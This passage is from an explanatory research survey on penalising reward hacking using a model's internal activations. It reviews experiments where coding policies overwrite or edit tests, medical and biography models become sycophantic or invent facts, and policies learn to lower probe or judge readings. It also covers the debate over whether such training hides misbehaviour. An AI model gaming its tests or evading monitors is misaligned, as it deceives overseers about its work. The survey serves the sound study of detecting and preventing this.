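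Routing a few labelled episodes also affects what the agent learns from the rest, an effect Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Once the ghost module has learned to find ghosts, it also contributes when the agent approaches an unlabelled ghost. This reduces the error, which weakens the training signal for the other module to learn the same skill. Absorption resembles preventative steering, except that a trained module, rather than a fixed vector, provides the unwanted behaviour.

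Absorption would be useful against reward hacking because any detector misses some hacks. Cloud and colleagues tested gradient routing on a small language model that wrote children's stories, trying to remove its ability to write about forests. When they labelled only some of the forest stories, gradient routing removed more of the ability than leaving the labelled stories out of training did. But the model also got worse at other stories, and the damage grew as they routed more data.

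Cloud and colleagues saw the side effects more clearly in a model with 0.7 billion parameters. They routed 20 words related to virology to a small region of the network and then deleted that region. The loss rose by 1.69 on virology texts and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the deletion initially harmed performance on both. They then trained the model briefly on web text to repair it, and on two virology documents to see whether the knowledge would return. Afterward, the loss was still 0.18 higher on virology texts but only 0.03 higher on web text.

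The labels in these experiments came from keywords and from the game, but a probe inside the model could supply them instead, and the rollouts it flagged as suspicious could be routed to a module intended for hacks. The harder problem is that honest and dishonest coding solutions use many of the same skills. Cloud and colleagues acknowledge that, for their approach to work, the policy must still behave coherently after the module is deleted. This is much easier to achieve on a 5 × 5 grid than in coding tasks.

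### Penalties on internal change

An ordinary KL penalty penalizes a harmless change of wording like any other change in the model's probabilities. A penalty on internal quantities might leave more room for useful changes if researchers choose the right quantities.

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2024), in *Constrain Alignment with Sparse Autoencoders*, replaced the KL term in a form of direct preference optimisation. This kind of training uses recorded pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model, and the policy doesn't sample any answers of its own. Their method, FPO, measures how far the strongest SAE features have moved from those of the starting model:

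D = (1/k) · Σ (cᵢ − cᵢ,start)²,

where cᵢ is the pooled activation of feature i over the whole answer. The penalty added to the preference loss depends on

D(rejected answer) − stop(D(preferred answer)).

No gradient passes through the second term, so the penalty directly restrains feature changes only on the rejected answer.

FPO's main benefit is that it needs less compute and memory than a token-level KL penalty, which has to compare probabilities for all of the roughly 265,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary at every position. FPO has far fewer values to compare, because fewer than 50 of the 16,000 SAE features are strongly active at once, and it can store the starting model's values in advance. It used about 17% less memory than TDPO-2, a method with a token-level KL penalty.

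FPO's answers were about as good as TDPO-2's. On one benchmark, FPO won 54.0% of comparisons with TDPO-2 for Gemma-2-2B, but 50.9% after correcting for length. For the 9-billion-parameter model, the figures were 49.9% and 50.2%. Yin and colleagues claim an improvement of over 5 points compared with state-of-the-art methods, but in their results FPO has a margin that large only over the supervised starting model.

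FPO normally selects features by how strongly they activate, so its penalty doesn't target a particular exploit. In another experiment, Yin and colleagues selected features by meaning. Constraining the features for French reduced the share of French answers from 80% to 3%, while the model still produced German and Italian at rates of 45% and 50%. Constraining features related to harm reduced the success rate of attacks from 30% to 5%, but constraining features related to safety raised it to 80%. Selecting features by meaning gives more precise control than a KL penalty, but it also makes a mislabelled feature more dangerous. None of these experiments measured reward hacking.

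Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, did study reward hacking, and they used full reinforcement learning. Their internal quantity is neither a probe nor a direction for a concept. They define the energy of a set of activations as the sum of its absolute values, so (3, −1, 2) has an energy of 6. The energy loss of the final layer is

ΔE = energy of its input − energy of its output,

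averaged over the answer's tokens. It rose steadily during RLHF in all the models they tested, and it rose most on answers that GPT-4 labelled as hacked. Their method, EPPO, subtracts a penalty from the reward:

r′ = r − η · |ΔE_policy − ΔE_start|,

where ΔE_start is the starting model's energy loss for the same prompt and η sets the strength of the penalty. Strictly speaking this does change the reward, as the usual KL penalty does. The reading comes from the live policy, but no gradient passes through it.

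GPT-4 preferred EPPO's answers more often than those from RLHF with a KL penalty. For Llama3-8B, EPPO won 59% of comparisons and lost 11% on helpfulness prompts, and won 46% and lost 21% on harmlessness prompts. The rest were ties. The advantage nearly disappeared for Mistral-7B on harmlessness prompts, where EPPO won 36% and lost 34%. The KL penalty prevented the decline late in training that is typical of reward hacking, but it also limited the gains. EPPO avoided the decline too and ended higher.

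The theory behind the method is weaker. Miao and colleagues derive a limit on how much information an answer Y carries about its prompt X:

I(X; Y) ≤ E[(ΔE + α)²] / 2σ² + log √(2πσ²),

where α is the average energy of the output minus that of the input, and σ is a constant. They infer that a rise in energy loss, up to a threshold, lowers this limit and so makes answers less relevant. But by this definition, α is exactly minus the average of ΔE. The expression in the square brackets therefore measures only how much the energy loss varies between prompts, and an equal rise on every prompt would leave the limit unchanged.

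Their measurements are better support for a connection. Answers with an excessive energy loss depended less on the preceding conversation, as measured by how much harder they were to predict without it. A policy could still learn to keep its energy loss normal while padding its answers, since the penalty depends on a single number from its own activations. That doesn't seem to have happened in these runs, because GPT-4 judged the text itself and found far fewer hacked answers under EPPO.

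### Removing irrelevant features from a circuit

The clearest use of a circuit comes from outside RLHF. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained a linear classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model, to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman. Gender and profession therefore predicted the labels equally well, so no one could tell from the classifier's scores on that data which one it had learned. A reward model has the same problem if the better answer in its training data is nearly always the longer one.

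Their method, SHIFT, starts by finding the circuit behind the classifier's decisions. The effect of an SAE feature is the change in a measure of performance when researchers set the feature to zero:

effect = m(x with fᵢ = 0) − m(x),

where m can be the classifier's loss on biography x. If the loss rises from 0.1 to 0.7, the feature has an effect of 0.6. Marks and colleagues used gradients to estimate these effects and the connections between features. They kept the features with the largest effects, which gave a circuit of 67.

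They then read texts that activated each feature and judged whether it was relevant to a person's profession. They rejected 55 of the 67, including features that promote language associated with women, and set those to zero. Finally, they trained the edited classifier a little more on the original data. They tested each version on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses:

| | Accuracy on profession | Agreement with gender | Accuracy on the worst group |
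|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons removed | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Chance would give 50% agreement with gender, so removing the features eliminated nearly all of the bias. The comparison favors neurons, because Marks and colleagues used the balanced data to choose which neurons to remove. When they tried to judge neurons by reading texts, they could interpret almost none of them.

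The bias did not return after retraining, even though gender still predicted every label in the data. This fits Nanda's rule, since profession offered another way to fit the labels. A linear classifier may also have been limited in how much it could rebuild of what the researchers had removed, whereas fine-tuning can change all of a policy's layers.

Marks and colleagues used the circuit mainly to get a list of features to judge. They judged each feature separately and did not directly use the connections between them. They designed SHIFT to work without knowing the unwanted signal in advance, but they made these judgements themselves and knew that the signal was gender. They could judge 67 features by hand, but this may not be feasible for the features behind a large reward model's scores. Their SAEs also left between 1% and 15% of the variation in Pythia's activations unexplained, and a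 shortcut in that remainder would not appear on the list as a readable feature.

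## Experiments that use internal signals to stop reward hacking in code

Coding tasks are convenient for testing internal signals in actual reinforcement learning because hacks are easy to count. In the published experiments, none of which uses a circuit, a penalty based on a probe or a single direction often prevents most of the hacking, but the size of the penalty matters about as much as the quality of the detector.

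### The overwritable-test benchmark

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025), in *Steering RL Training*, compared several interventions on one task. They trained Qwen3-4B for 200 GRPO steps on 992 medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. They told the model in the prompt that a function called run_tests() would check its answer, but not that an answer could define its own run_tests(), which would replace the real tests. Passing the tests earned 3 points and correct formatting earned 0.5.

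An answer counted as a hack if it passed its own tests but not the real ones. Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its answers. Without intervention, it found the loophole within 80 to 100 steps, and the trained models hacked in about 79% of their answers to held-out problems. In another 14%, they solved the problem but also replaced the tests. Models trained without the loophole hacked about 0% of the time.

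The benchmark paired two interventions, a penalty and screening, with several detectors. The ideal detector used the true labels, and weaker versions flipped some of those labels at random. Claude Haiku 4.5 served as a judge that read only the text. The probe was a logistic regression on layer 34 activations, trained on answers from models that had already learned to hack through this loophole or two similar ones. Each combination was run with only three random seeds, so only large differences would be detectable.

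With the true labels, the hacking rate stayed at about 0% under the penalty and 0.9% under screening. Models trained with either method also solved more problems than models trained without the loophole. The researchers found this surprising and did not explain it.

When the detector was imperfect, screening out flagged rollouts prevented hacking less reliably than penalizing them. With the probe, the penalty gave a hack rate of 0%, but the model hacked in one screening run. The judge's accuracy fell to about 50% during training, although it still caught 85–95% of hacks. Penalties based on the judge gave some protection, but two of the three screening runs failed. Across all detectors, hacking exceeded 20% in four screening runs and one penalty run. Screening did less damage to coding ability, however. At the same detector accuracy, screened models solved 2.3 percentage points more problems,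 probably because honest answers flagged by mistake were discarded rather than penalized.

### How an 80% accurate probe beat a 90% accurate detector

The probe was only 80% accurate during the penalty runs, but the simulated detector with 90% accuracy did worse. Its hack rate averaged 15% because one of its three runs failed. Wong, Engels and Nanda suggest that the probe may detect something that precedes hacking.

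A simpler explanation is that the two accuracy figures reflect different errors. Each run generated 200 × 256 = 51,200 rollouts, and under the probe penalty at most 3 of them were hacks. The probe's 80% accuracy therefore means it wrongly flagged about a fifth of the rollouts that weren't hacks. Almost nothing can be inferred from it about how many hacks the probe would miss. The simulated detector missed 10% of hacks by design.

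Missing one hack in ten can be enough to start a breakout. In the failed run, a hack still earned 0.8 points on average, which is less than the average for an honest attempt. But most honest attempts fail and earn only 0.5, so hacking is the best option on a problem that the policy never solves. With a 3-point penalty, hacking such a problem only breaks even if every hack is caught. By about step 100, hacks made up 20% of the rollouts. Wong, Engels and Nanda calculate that a 4-point penalty would have lowered the average reward for a hack to −0.1 points, though it would also have punished false alarms more heavily.

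In the runs that ended up hacking, the detector's accuracy fell by about 16 points between the start and end of training. In the other runs, it fell slightly or rose. The policy may have learned to evade the detector, or the detector may have become less accurate because a hacking model writes answers unlike those it was built for. There were too few failed runs to tell which.

### Ten seeds and a less specialised probe

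The probe in this benchmark was trained on many examples of the hack it had to catch, which designers will often lack. In their 2026 follow-up, Wong and colleagues trained a probe on unrelated examples of deception instead, and the model still hacked in most runs. The follow-up was also a harder test because it used ten seeds and trained for 400 steps.

They then built an in-domain probe from the answers of three models that had learned to hack. When they repeated those three training runs with the probe as a penalty, none of the resulting models hacked. The probe also suppressed hacking on seven new seeds, but its readings on the policy being trained ended up 0.32 lower than on the starting model for the same text. The readings didn't shift on the repeated runs. So the policy can learn to lower a probe's readings even while its hack rate stays low.

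The in-domain result may look better than it should. According to the paper's appendix, these runs used a problem set of medium difficulty that overlaps with the problems used to train the probe. Easier problems reduce hacking by themselves. With no detector, the model hacked in every run on the hard set and in 60% of runs on the easy set, where hacking started about 70 steps later.

In the follow-up, a detector's accuracy before training was also a poor predictor of how well it worked during training. Four language models performed similarly as judges on a fixed set of answers, but policies trained against GLM 5.1 went on to solve 19.4% of problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained against the weaker Qwen3-235B. In three of the Qwen3-235B runs, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%. The other three judges' accuracy fell by 30–34% on the same runs, even though the policies had never trained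 against them, so a second judge is not an independent check.

Independent replications of the original benchmark are scarce. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking Through RL Training Interventions*, a page on a funding site, Wong puts the cost of the 2025 experiments at $7,909. A commenter there who uses the code writes that "it replicates," but gives no figures. *SimHack* (2026) uses the same loophole and reward, but to predict before training when hacking will appear.

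### Inoculation prompting

The 2025 benchmark also tested inoculation prompting, which needs no detector. The training prompt requests or permits the hack, so a model that hacks is acting within its instructions. Training should therefore teach the model to hack when told to, and have less effect on its behavior once researchers remove the instruction.

Wong, Engels and Nanda chose instructions that made the untrained model hack more often. After training with these instructions, some models rarely hacked once the instruction was removed, while others had learned the hack almost completely. The instruction that best prevented this learning explicitly described the loophole, but it also reduced coding performance the most.

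*Countdown-Code* (2026) reports a much clearer result. The models solve number puzzles by writing an expression in one file, and they can edit a second file that contains the code for checking it. The training prompt included a sentence saying that they could override this check. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B overrode it nearly 100% of the time during training, but almost never when the researchers removed that sentence.

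The more explicit instructions seem to work better, but a designer who can describe a loophole in that much detail could usually close it instead. A policy that hacks in nearly every training rollout also rarely produces real solutions to learn from, which may explain why coding performance fell on the benchmark.

### The rebound

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, used a very similar environment to study how hacking develops. They trained Phi-4-mini-instruct (about 4 billion parameters) and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct (about 3 billion) on LeetCode problems with the same rewards of 3 and 0.5 points. They chose these models because neither had gone through the kind of reinforcement learning on checkable tasks that later became standard, so any hacking should come from the new training.

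Both models went through three phases, a pattern that recurred across five seeds. For roughly the first 10 steps, they often rewrote the tests, but their own solutions failed the rewritten versions too. They then mostly attempted honest solutions until about step 25. Few of those succeeded, and the models went back to rewriting the tests, this time so that the tests always passed. Wu and Tang call this return the rebound.

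They suspected that the rebound happens because honest reward is scarce. When they tested this on easier problems, Phi-4-mini never rebounded, but Llama, which solved fewer problems, still did. They also limited how many correct rollouts could contribute to each update, and lowering the limit in stages from 50 to 10 made both models rebound sooner. This second test is more convincing because it changes how much honest reward is available without changing the problems. Its result also fits the failed 90% run, where hacking only had to earn more reward than a failed attempt.

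To find out what happens inside the model, Wu and Tang wrote 80 pairs of sentences for each of three concepts: taking shortcuts, deception and awareness of being evaluated. In one pair about shortcuts, the first sentence proposes closing support tickets without fixing anything because the metric rewards closures, and the second proposes fixing the problem. They read h at the last token of each sentence, in layers between 60% and 75% of the way through the network. They then computed the direction φ from 60 of the pairs as a difference between averages, as with a persona vector, and used the other 20 to check it.

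The shortcut direction tracked hacking best. Rollouts that hacked scored higher on it than rollouts that didn't in 97% of pairs. For control directions for verbosity, formality and code style, the figure was only 51–57%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Wu and Tang conclude that the models represent hacking mainly as opportunism, not deception. This conclusion relies heavily on the directions' labels. The published examples of "shortcut" sentences all describe gaming a metric or an evaluator, which is closer to reward hacking than the word suggests.

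### Advantage Modification

Wu and Tang then used the shortcut direction to change the rewards. Their method, Advantage Modification, gives each rollout a score s = φ·h and compares it with the other rollouts for the same prompt:

z = (s − group mean of s) / max(group standard deviation of s, 0.1).

The multiplicative version changes the reward to

r′ = r · (1 − α · σ(z)) if z > 0, otherwise r,

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) and α sets the strength. The additive version uses r′ = r − α · max(z, 0). GRPO then computes the advantages from r′ as usual.

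The group of four in the earlier example has a hack and an honest solution at 3.5 points each and two failed attempts at 0.5 each. If the hack has a shortcut score of 2 and the others have 0, the mean score is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87, so the hack's z is 1.73 and σ(z) is 0.85. At α = 2, the value in Wu and Tang's main experiments, the hack's reward becomes 3.5 × (1 − 1.70) = −2.45, and its advantage falls from +1 to about −1.4.

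At this strength, the method imposes a penalty of nearly 6 points, although Wu and Tang describe it as a discount. At α = 1 it is a discount, because the hack's reward stays positive at 0.53, which is still slightly more than a failed attempt earns.

The difference becomes clearer when hacks are more common. This table gives the modified reward for each hack if hacks score 2 and other rollouts score 0:

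| Hacks in a group of four | Multiplicative, α = 1 | Multiplicative, α = 2 | Additive, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | −2.45 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.94 | −1.62 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 1.26 | −0.98 | 2.35 |

Only the multiplicative version at α = 2 always ranks a hack below a failed attempt. The additive penalty works against a single hack but weakens as hacking becomes more common, because each hack then differs less from the rest of its group. The results for Phi-4-mini follow the same order, with final hack rates of 84.0% for the multiplicative version at α = 1, 64.8% for the additive version and 24.9% for the multiplicative version at α = 2.

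The formula can also penalise honest solutions and spare hacks. Since σ(z) exceeds 0.5 whenever z is positive, at α = 2 every rollout with an above-average score gets a negative reward, however small the difference. In a group without hacks, this could affect about half of the honest solutions. In a group containing only hacks, those with below-average scores keep their full reward. Wu and Tang penalise only above-average scores so that the policy has no incentive to suppress its scores, but comparing each score with the group restores some of that incentive.

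The first problem seems to have done little harm. When Wu and Tang applied the method in an environment without the loophole, Phi-4-mini solved 15.0% of the test problems, compared with 15.2% after ordinary training.

The paper says the method uses the hidden state of "the prompt's last token", but the reported results can't come from the method as written. In these models, a token's activations depend only on that token and those before it, so this state is the same for every answer to a given prompt. Every rollout in a group would have the same score, every z would be zero, and the method would do nothing. Wu and Tang probably mean the last token of the prompt and answer together, but anyone reproducing the method would need to check.

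### Results and comparisons

These are the main results. Wu and Tang measured hack rates with the loophole open and the share of problems solved with it closed:

| | Phi-4-mini: hack rate | Phi-4-mini: solved | Llama-3.2-3B: hack rate | Llama-3.2-3B: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Direction removed while sampling | 72.3% | 6.1% | 53.4% | 3.0% |
| Additive version | 64.8% | 4.2% | 47.8% | 3.0% |
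| Penalty from an LLM judge | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Multiplicative version | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |
| Trained without the loophole | 2.5% | 15.2% | 1.9% | 6.8% |

The multiplicative version recovered most of the lost coding ability, which is good evidence that the policy had spent more of its training on honest solutions. The researchers chose α using Phi-4-mini, so the results on other models are a fairer test. Besides Llama, they tested Qwen3-4B, where the hack rate fell from 79.0% to 18.1%, and Qwen3-8B, where it fell from 75.2% to 16.0%. The untreated rate for Qwen3-4B nearly matches the 79% in the 2025 benchmark.

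Much of the improvement didn't require access to activations. The judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, had only a general instruction to look for attempts to exploit the evaluator, and it came within 7 points of the multiplicative version on Phi-4-mini and 9 points on Llama. Wu and Tang say the judge was weaker because it acts only at inference time, but elsewhere they describe it as a penalty during training. Another possible explanation is that the judge's penalty was smaller than the 6 points in the example above. The table also has no error bars, so gaps of this size could partly reflect the choice of seed.

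Removing the shortcut direction while the policy sampled its training rollouts was much less effective. *Steering Away From Shortcuts*, a thesis from the University of California San Diego, tested a similar edit on a finished model without training it further. It used ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks whose tests contradict the written instructions, so a solution can pass only by violating the instructions. On 103 tasks, subtracting a "cheating direction" from the activations while the model read the prompt reduced the cheating rate from 7.8% to 3.8%. Also subtracting it while the model wrote its answer reduced the rate to 1.0%.

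The share of tasks that the model solved legitimately also fell, from 23.3% to 12.6% and 13.5%. When the edit applied only to the prompt, cheating and legitimate solutions both fell by about half, so the edit may have made the model less effective in general. Applying the edit throughout the answer reduced cheating by a larger proportion than legitimate solutions, but it prevented cheating on about seven tasks and lost about ten legitimate solutions.

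### How large the penalty has to be

In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of a probe penalty so far, with 8 to 16 seeds per setting. They trained Qwen3-8B as an agent that had up to three turns to write code, run the visible tests and revise. The reward was 1 for passing the visible tests, minus λ times the probe's reading, a value from 0 to 1 taken while the policy wrote.

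These are the results from one of their two training set-ups, with 16 seeds per row. The middle column gives the share of passing answers that cheated, so it isn't directly comparable with the hack rates above:

| λ | Cheating among passing answers | Honest passes per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 81.6% | 8.2% |
| 0.5 | 81.3% | 9.5% |
| 1 | 29.8% | 23.1% |
| 10 | 2.7% | 27.4% |

In the other set-up, λ = 2 was enough to reduce cheating to 2.4%. This pattern makes sense because an honest failure earns about 0, while a hack with the highest possible reading earns 0.5 with λ = 0.5, 0 with λ = 1, and −1 with λ = 2. The effectiveness of Advantage Modification also jumped once a hack earned less than a failed attempt.

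A penalty also has to keep working as training continues. When Jiang and colleagues continued training at λ = 1, cheating fell to 0.0% over steps 260 to 360. They also tested a penalty based on a different probe, which reads the activations after a question asking the model whether it responded truthfully and a prefilled answer of "Yes". Cheating remained at 50.9% under that penalty. Each figure comes from only six seeds, but the gap suggests that the choice of activations can matter a lot.

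GPT-5.4 judged which answers were honest, so hidden tests are a useful second check. The share of attempts that were judged honest and passed the hidden tests rose from 3–6% without a penalty to 16–17% with a strong one. The policy had therefore improved at the task, not merely changed how its answers looked to the judge.

One weakness is that the prompts told the agent to pass the tests "by any means necessary". Much of the cheating may have been obedience to that instruction, which could make it easier or harder to train away than a hack the policy discovered on its own.

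Jiang and colleagues also found that detectors work better when trained to flag failed attempts to cheat as well as successful ones. If an agent tampers with one test and then fails another, a label based on success marks the rollout as not cheating. On tasks with editable tests, detectors trained on such labels ranked a cheating attempt above an honest one only 13–65% of the time. Training on labels that counted any attempt as cheating raised this to 96–99.8%. Wong and colleagues' true labels had a similar gap, which helps explain why screening with them sometimes failed.

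### Whether activations add anything to the text

One objection to all these experiments is that the hack is visible in the answer. In the 2025 benchmark, a simple search for a new definition of run_tests() would find every case. Wu and Tang acknowledge that restricting write access to the tests is generally simpler than their method, and present the environment as a controlled way to study hacking.

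One small, unreviewed experiment followed up on this objection by training Qwen2.5-0.5B to evaluate arithmetic expressions. The checking program had a planted bug that also accepted the result of treating every minus sign as a plus. The policy never found the bug by itself. The experimenter then printed the wrong value in the prompt as a hint, showed an example that copied it, and made the expressions harder. Within about five steps, the policy copied the hint every time and its true accuracy fell from 64% to 0%.

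A linear probe separated hacks from honest answers with a score of 0.998, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But checking whether the answer matched the hint scored 1, and the size of the answer alone scored 0.98. Before the policy started to write, the probe scored only 0.565, so it gave no useful early warning.

The experimenter next tried to produce a hack that was harder to spot by requiring the policy to show several lines of working. The policy then learned to do the arithmetic instead of hacking, and accuracy rose from 78% to 91%. The experimenter concludes that a hack on a checkable task tends to be either obvious or too rare for training to reinforce, but one toy task and single runs are too little evidence for this. METR's examples from GPT-5.6 Sol include exploits spread over several submissions, which a simple text search could easily miss.

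Jiang and colleagues provide better evidence for a weaker version of the objection. A probe on the activations ranked a cheating rollout above an honest one on the same problem 98.7% of the time, compared with 98.5% for a classifier using 22 simple features of the final code and tests. Combining the two raised this to 99.7%. Using the classifier without activations as a penalty held the policy's cheating rate at 1.2%, and the policy did not learn to evade the classifier within 240 steps.

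Other text-based detectors were much less robust. A classifier based on word frequencies initially ranked rollouts correctly 96% of the time, but this fell to 14% by step 240 of training against it. By then, cheating had reappeared in 46% of the passing training rollouts. An activation probe not used in that training still flagged 96% of the cheating answers. Activations may therefore be most useful in code as a second check on a text-based detector, even when they add little to its initial accuracy.

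### From code to rewards without a simple check

Internal signals should be more useful where no program can recognise the hack. Wong and colleagues built two such environments for their follow-up. In the first, Qwen3-4B answers medical questions that end with the patient's suggested diagnosis, which is wrong half the time. Another language model compares each answer with a physician's and gives 1 point if they agree. An incorrect answer still gets 0.5 points if it agrees with the patient. Training without a detector makes Qwen3-4B more sycophantic.

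Their first attempt with a sycophancy probe had no effect. They then replaced hard questions with easier ones, used the probe to screen rollouts and lowered its threshold so that it caught more hacks. This cut the rate of sycophantic answers by 22.4 percentage points, to about the level of a model trained without the faulty reward. Accuracy fell by only 1.2 points, even though the new threshold flagged 48% of non-sycophantic answers in a validation set. An improved text judge did about as well, cutting the rate by 23.2 points with no loss of accuracy.

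In the second environment, the model writes short biographies and is rewarded too much for detail, which teaches it to invent facts. Here the improved probe reduced hacking by only 9 points, compared with 86.2 for the improved judge. The probe caught 30% of the hacks that emerged during training. These results don't support the idea that a probe will outperform a judge that reads the text when the hack is less obvious, though a probe trained on better examples might.

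Unlike RLHF, neither environment uses a reward model trained on human preferences. Experiments with such reward models have mostly placed the detector outside the policy. In Adversarial Reward Auditing, Beigi and colleagues train an auditor to withhold reward during RLHF when the reward model's activations suggest an exploit. *IR³* penalises sparse-autoencoder features of a reconstructed reward. EPPO uses a signal from the policy during ordinary RLHF, but it penalises changes in energy loss, which isn't a detector for any particular hack. Unlike the coding experiments, none of the three penalises a policy for what a probe finds in the policy's own activations.

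## The argument that such training hides the behaviour

A policy that no longer triggers a probe may have stopped cheating, or it may be cheating in a way the probe misses. Critics of training on internal signals expect the second outcome to be the usual one, and think it leaves developers worse off than if they had never trained on the probe.

Eliezer Yudkowsky gave an early version of this argument in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022). He wrote that optimising against a detector of unaligned thoughts produces some thoughts that are more aligned and some that are only harder to detect. Zvi Mowshowitz gave the practice its popular name in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025). His rule is that developers may train on a model's final output but never on what they learn by looking at how the model produced it, because they need that information to detect misbehaviour. Steven Byrnes quotes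 both in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026). He thinks they are right about straightforward versions of the practice in language models, but he defends a version for systems built differently.

The argument has five steps:

1. A detector is an imperfect proxy for the behaviour, so it misses some hacks.
2. Training strengthens whatever earns reward, including the hacks that the detector misses.
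3. On a hard task, the policy may come across those hacks more often than it comes across honest solutions.
4. The behaviour can therefore survive training while the detector's readings fall.
5. Developers who relied on the detector then know less about their model than they did before.

Such training can reduce reward hacking and still leave developers worse informed about which models hack. Suppose a developer trains 100 models, 50 of which hack, and discards every model that a detector flags. If the detector catches 90% of the hacking models and never flags one that doesn't hack, 55 models pass and 5 of them hack, or 9%. Now suppose the developer also uses the detector as a training signal, which halves the number of hacking models to 25, but the detector catches only 20% of those. Then 95 models pass and 20 of them hack, or 21%. Fewer models hack overall, but a model that passes is more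 than twice as likely to hack. Barez and colleagues list this kind of false confidence, based on partial or incorrect understanding, among the risks of using interpretability for safety.

The opposite result is also possible. If training had left only 5 hacking models, the developer would have ended up with 5% instead of 9%, even if the detector had missed all of them. So the dispute is largely about how much of the behaviour such training removes and how much it reduces the detector's accuracy.

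### Imperfect detectors and scarce honest rewards

Neither side claims that current detectors are perfect. Byrnes would make an exception for interpretability thorough enough to detect every problematic thought, but he considers that unlikely.

Nanda objects that every training signal is an imperfect proxy. He describes the current convention as training on behaviour, avoiding training on written reasoning and mostly ignoring the internals. He sees no fundamental reason why training on behaviour should be acceptable and training on internals forbidden, and thinks only experiments can settle the question. He also argues that some goals are easier to specify using a model's internals, such as whether it did something for the right reasons, or behaved well only because it knew somebody was watching.

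Goodfire's plan to choose which parts of a gradient to keep can also be criticised as imperfect, because the choice depends on how accurately the parts are labelled, and anything the sparse autoencoder (SAE) fails to capture goes through unexamined.

The damage an imperfect detector does depends on how often honest attempts earn reward. Suppose a policy hacks in 100 of 1,000 rollouts and makes an honest attempt in the other 900, and the detector catches 95% of the hacks. Training then reinforces the 5 hacks the detector missed. If 40% of the honest attempts succeed, training also reinforces 360 honest solutions, and the 5 hacks hardly matter. If only one honest attempt succeeds, training reinforces 5 hacks and 1 honest solution.

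This makes the argument much weaker for some applications than for others. Goodfire's model could avoid false claims by retracting them, which was easy to learn and earned reward. The coding policies that Wu and Tang studied went back to rewriting the tests because honest solutions were rare. A developer could reduce the risk of concealment without changing the detector by starting with easier problems. But if the policy eventually needs to learn from problems it can barely solve, this only postpones the risk.

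### What a frozen copy leaves in place

A frozen copy prevents representation evasion but not semantic evasion. The policy can still by chance produce a hack that the detector misses, and training then reinforces that hack.

Byrnes has worked out in some detail how a detector could feed into the reward without directly undermining itself. His example is human compassion. People feel bad when they believe that a friend is suffering, even if the friend is far away, so some part of the brain must turn a belief into a reward signal. Byrnes counts this as interpretability in the training loop. He treats a detector as anything that takes in activations and puts out a number. It could be a linear probe, or a team of researchers who pause the model at every step, study its activations for a week and score them for scheming from 0 to 10.

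He thinks that compassion survives because the brain stores beliefs and desires separately and updates them in different ways. In his simplified model, the value that a person puts on a thought or plan is

value = v · b,

where b is the pattern that represents the thought among the person's beliefs, and v is a set of learned weights that represents desires. Prediction trains b, while reward trains only v. A detector that reads b can change the reward, but the reward can't directly change b to fool the detector. A language model has no such division. Reinforcement learning adjusts the weights that produce its activations along with the weights that use them.

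A frozen copy reproduces part of this arrangement, because the reward can't change the activations that the detector reads. It also shares the arrangement's remaining weakness, which Byrnes acknowledged in a note added to his post. Suppose a system already has two deceptive plans, and only one sets off an alarm connected to the reward. Prediction doesn't push the system towards the other plan, but if the system carries it out by chance, the reward makes it more likely to do so again. The system may also reach that plan gradually, if a plan that partly avoids the alarm earns part of the reward. Byrnes still considers this much less obviously doomed than the usual set-up, because the reward can't directly create a plan that avoids the alarm unless the system's beliefs already contain it.

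He also does not think that compassion is especially robust in people. In his account, they can learn to direct their attention so that the reaction never starts. They still understand perfectly well how somebody else feels, but the connection between that belief and desire weakens or disappears. This resembles a policy that still represents its hack internally while the probe's reading stays low.

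It is unclear how to build the separation into a language model. A commenter on Byrnes's post suggests using gradient routing so that updates from the detector reach only the weights responsible for desires. The commenter admits that such weights may not exist, and that creating them might make the model less capable.

Another commenter proposes using an automated process to improve the model's prompt instead of its weights. People would then read the finished prompt to see what the process had learned. The prompt works only if the model understands it, which favours clear instructions. Nobody penalises the prompt's contents during training, so training creates no pressure to disguise them. The proposal depends on people understanding the prompt as well as the model does, which the commenter thinks is probably reasonable for current models but may not be for much more capable ones. It also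 gives up whatever a model can learn only through its weights.

Researchers and commenters disagree about whether it helps to keep the gradient from passing through the detector. A commenter on Nanda's post expects a penalty on the reward to do more harm than backpropagation through the probe, because backpropagation would probably break only that probe, whereas evasion learned through reinforcement learning would carry over to others. Nanda replied that he would rather do the research than guess. Wong and colleagues' experiments offer a little support for the worry, since language-model judges that took no part in training also became less accurate. But those judges all read the same text, so they may share blind spots that different probes would not.

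### Whether the detector stops working

The critics predict that training against a detector will eventually make it useless. Goodfire's results on hallucinations are the best-known evidence against this. Goodfire writes that the method kept working over billions of tokens of reinforcement learning. The probes also still worked on the trained policy.

The probe's agreement across the two copies is only weak evidence against concealment, because with a frozen copy the policy gained nothing by changing its own activations. If the policy had instead learned wording that misleads the probe, the probe would probably make the same mistake on both copies, and its results would still agree.

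Wu and Tang found that training left their concept directions almost unchanged, with cosines of at least 0.99 between the old and new versions. That is an angle of at most about 8 degrees, while two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles. The directions therefore still separated the researchers' contrasting examples in much the same way.

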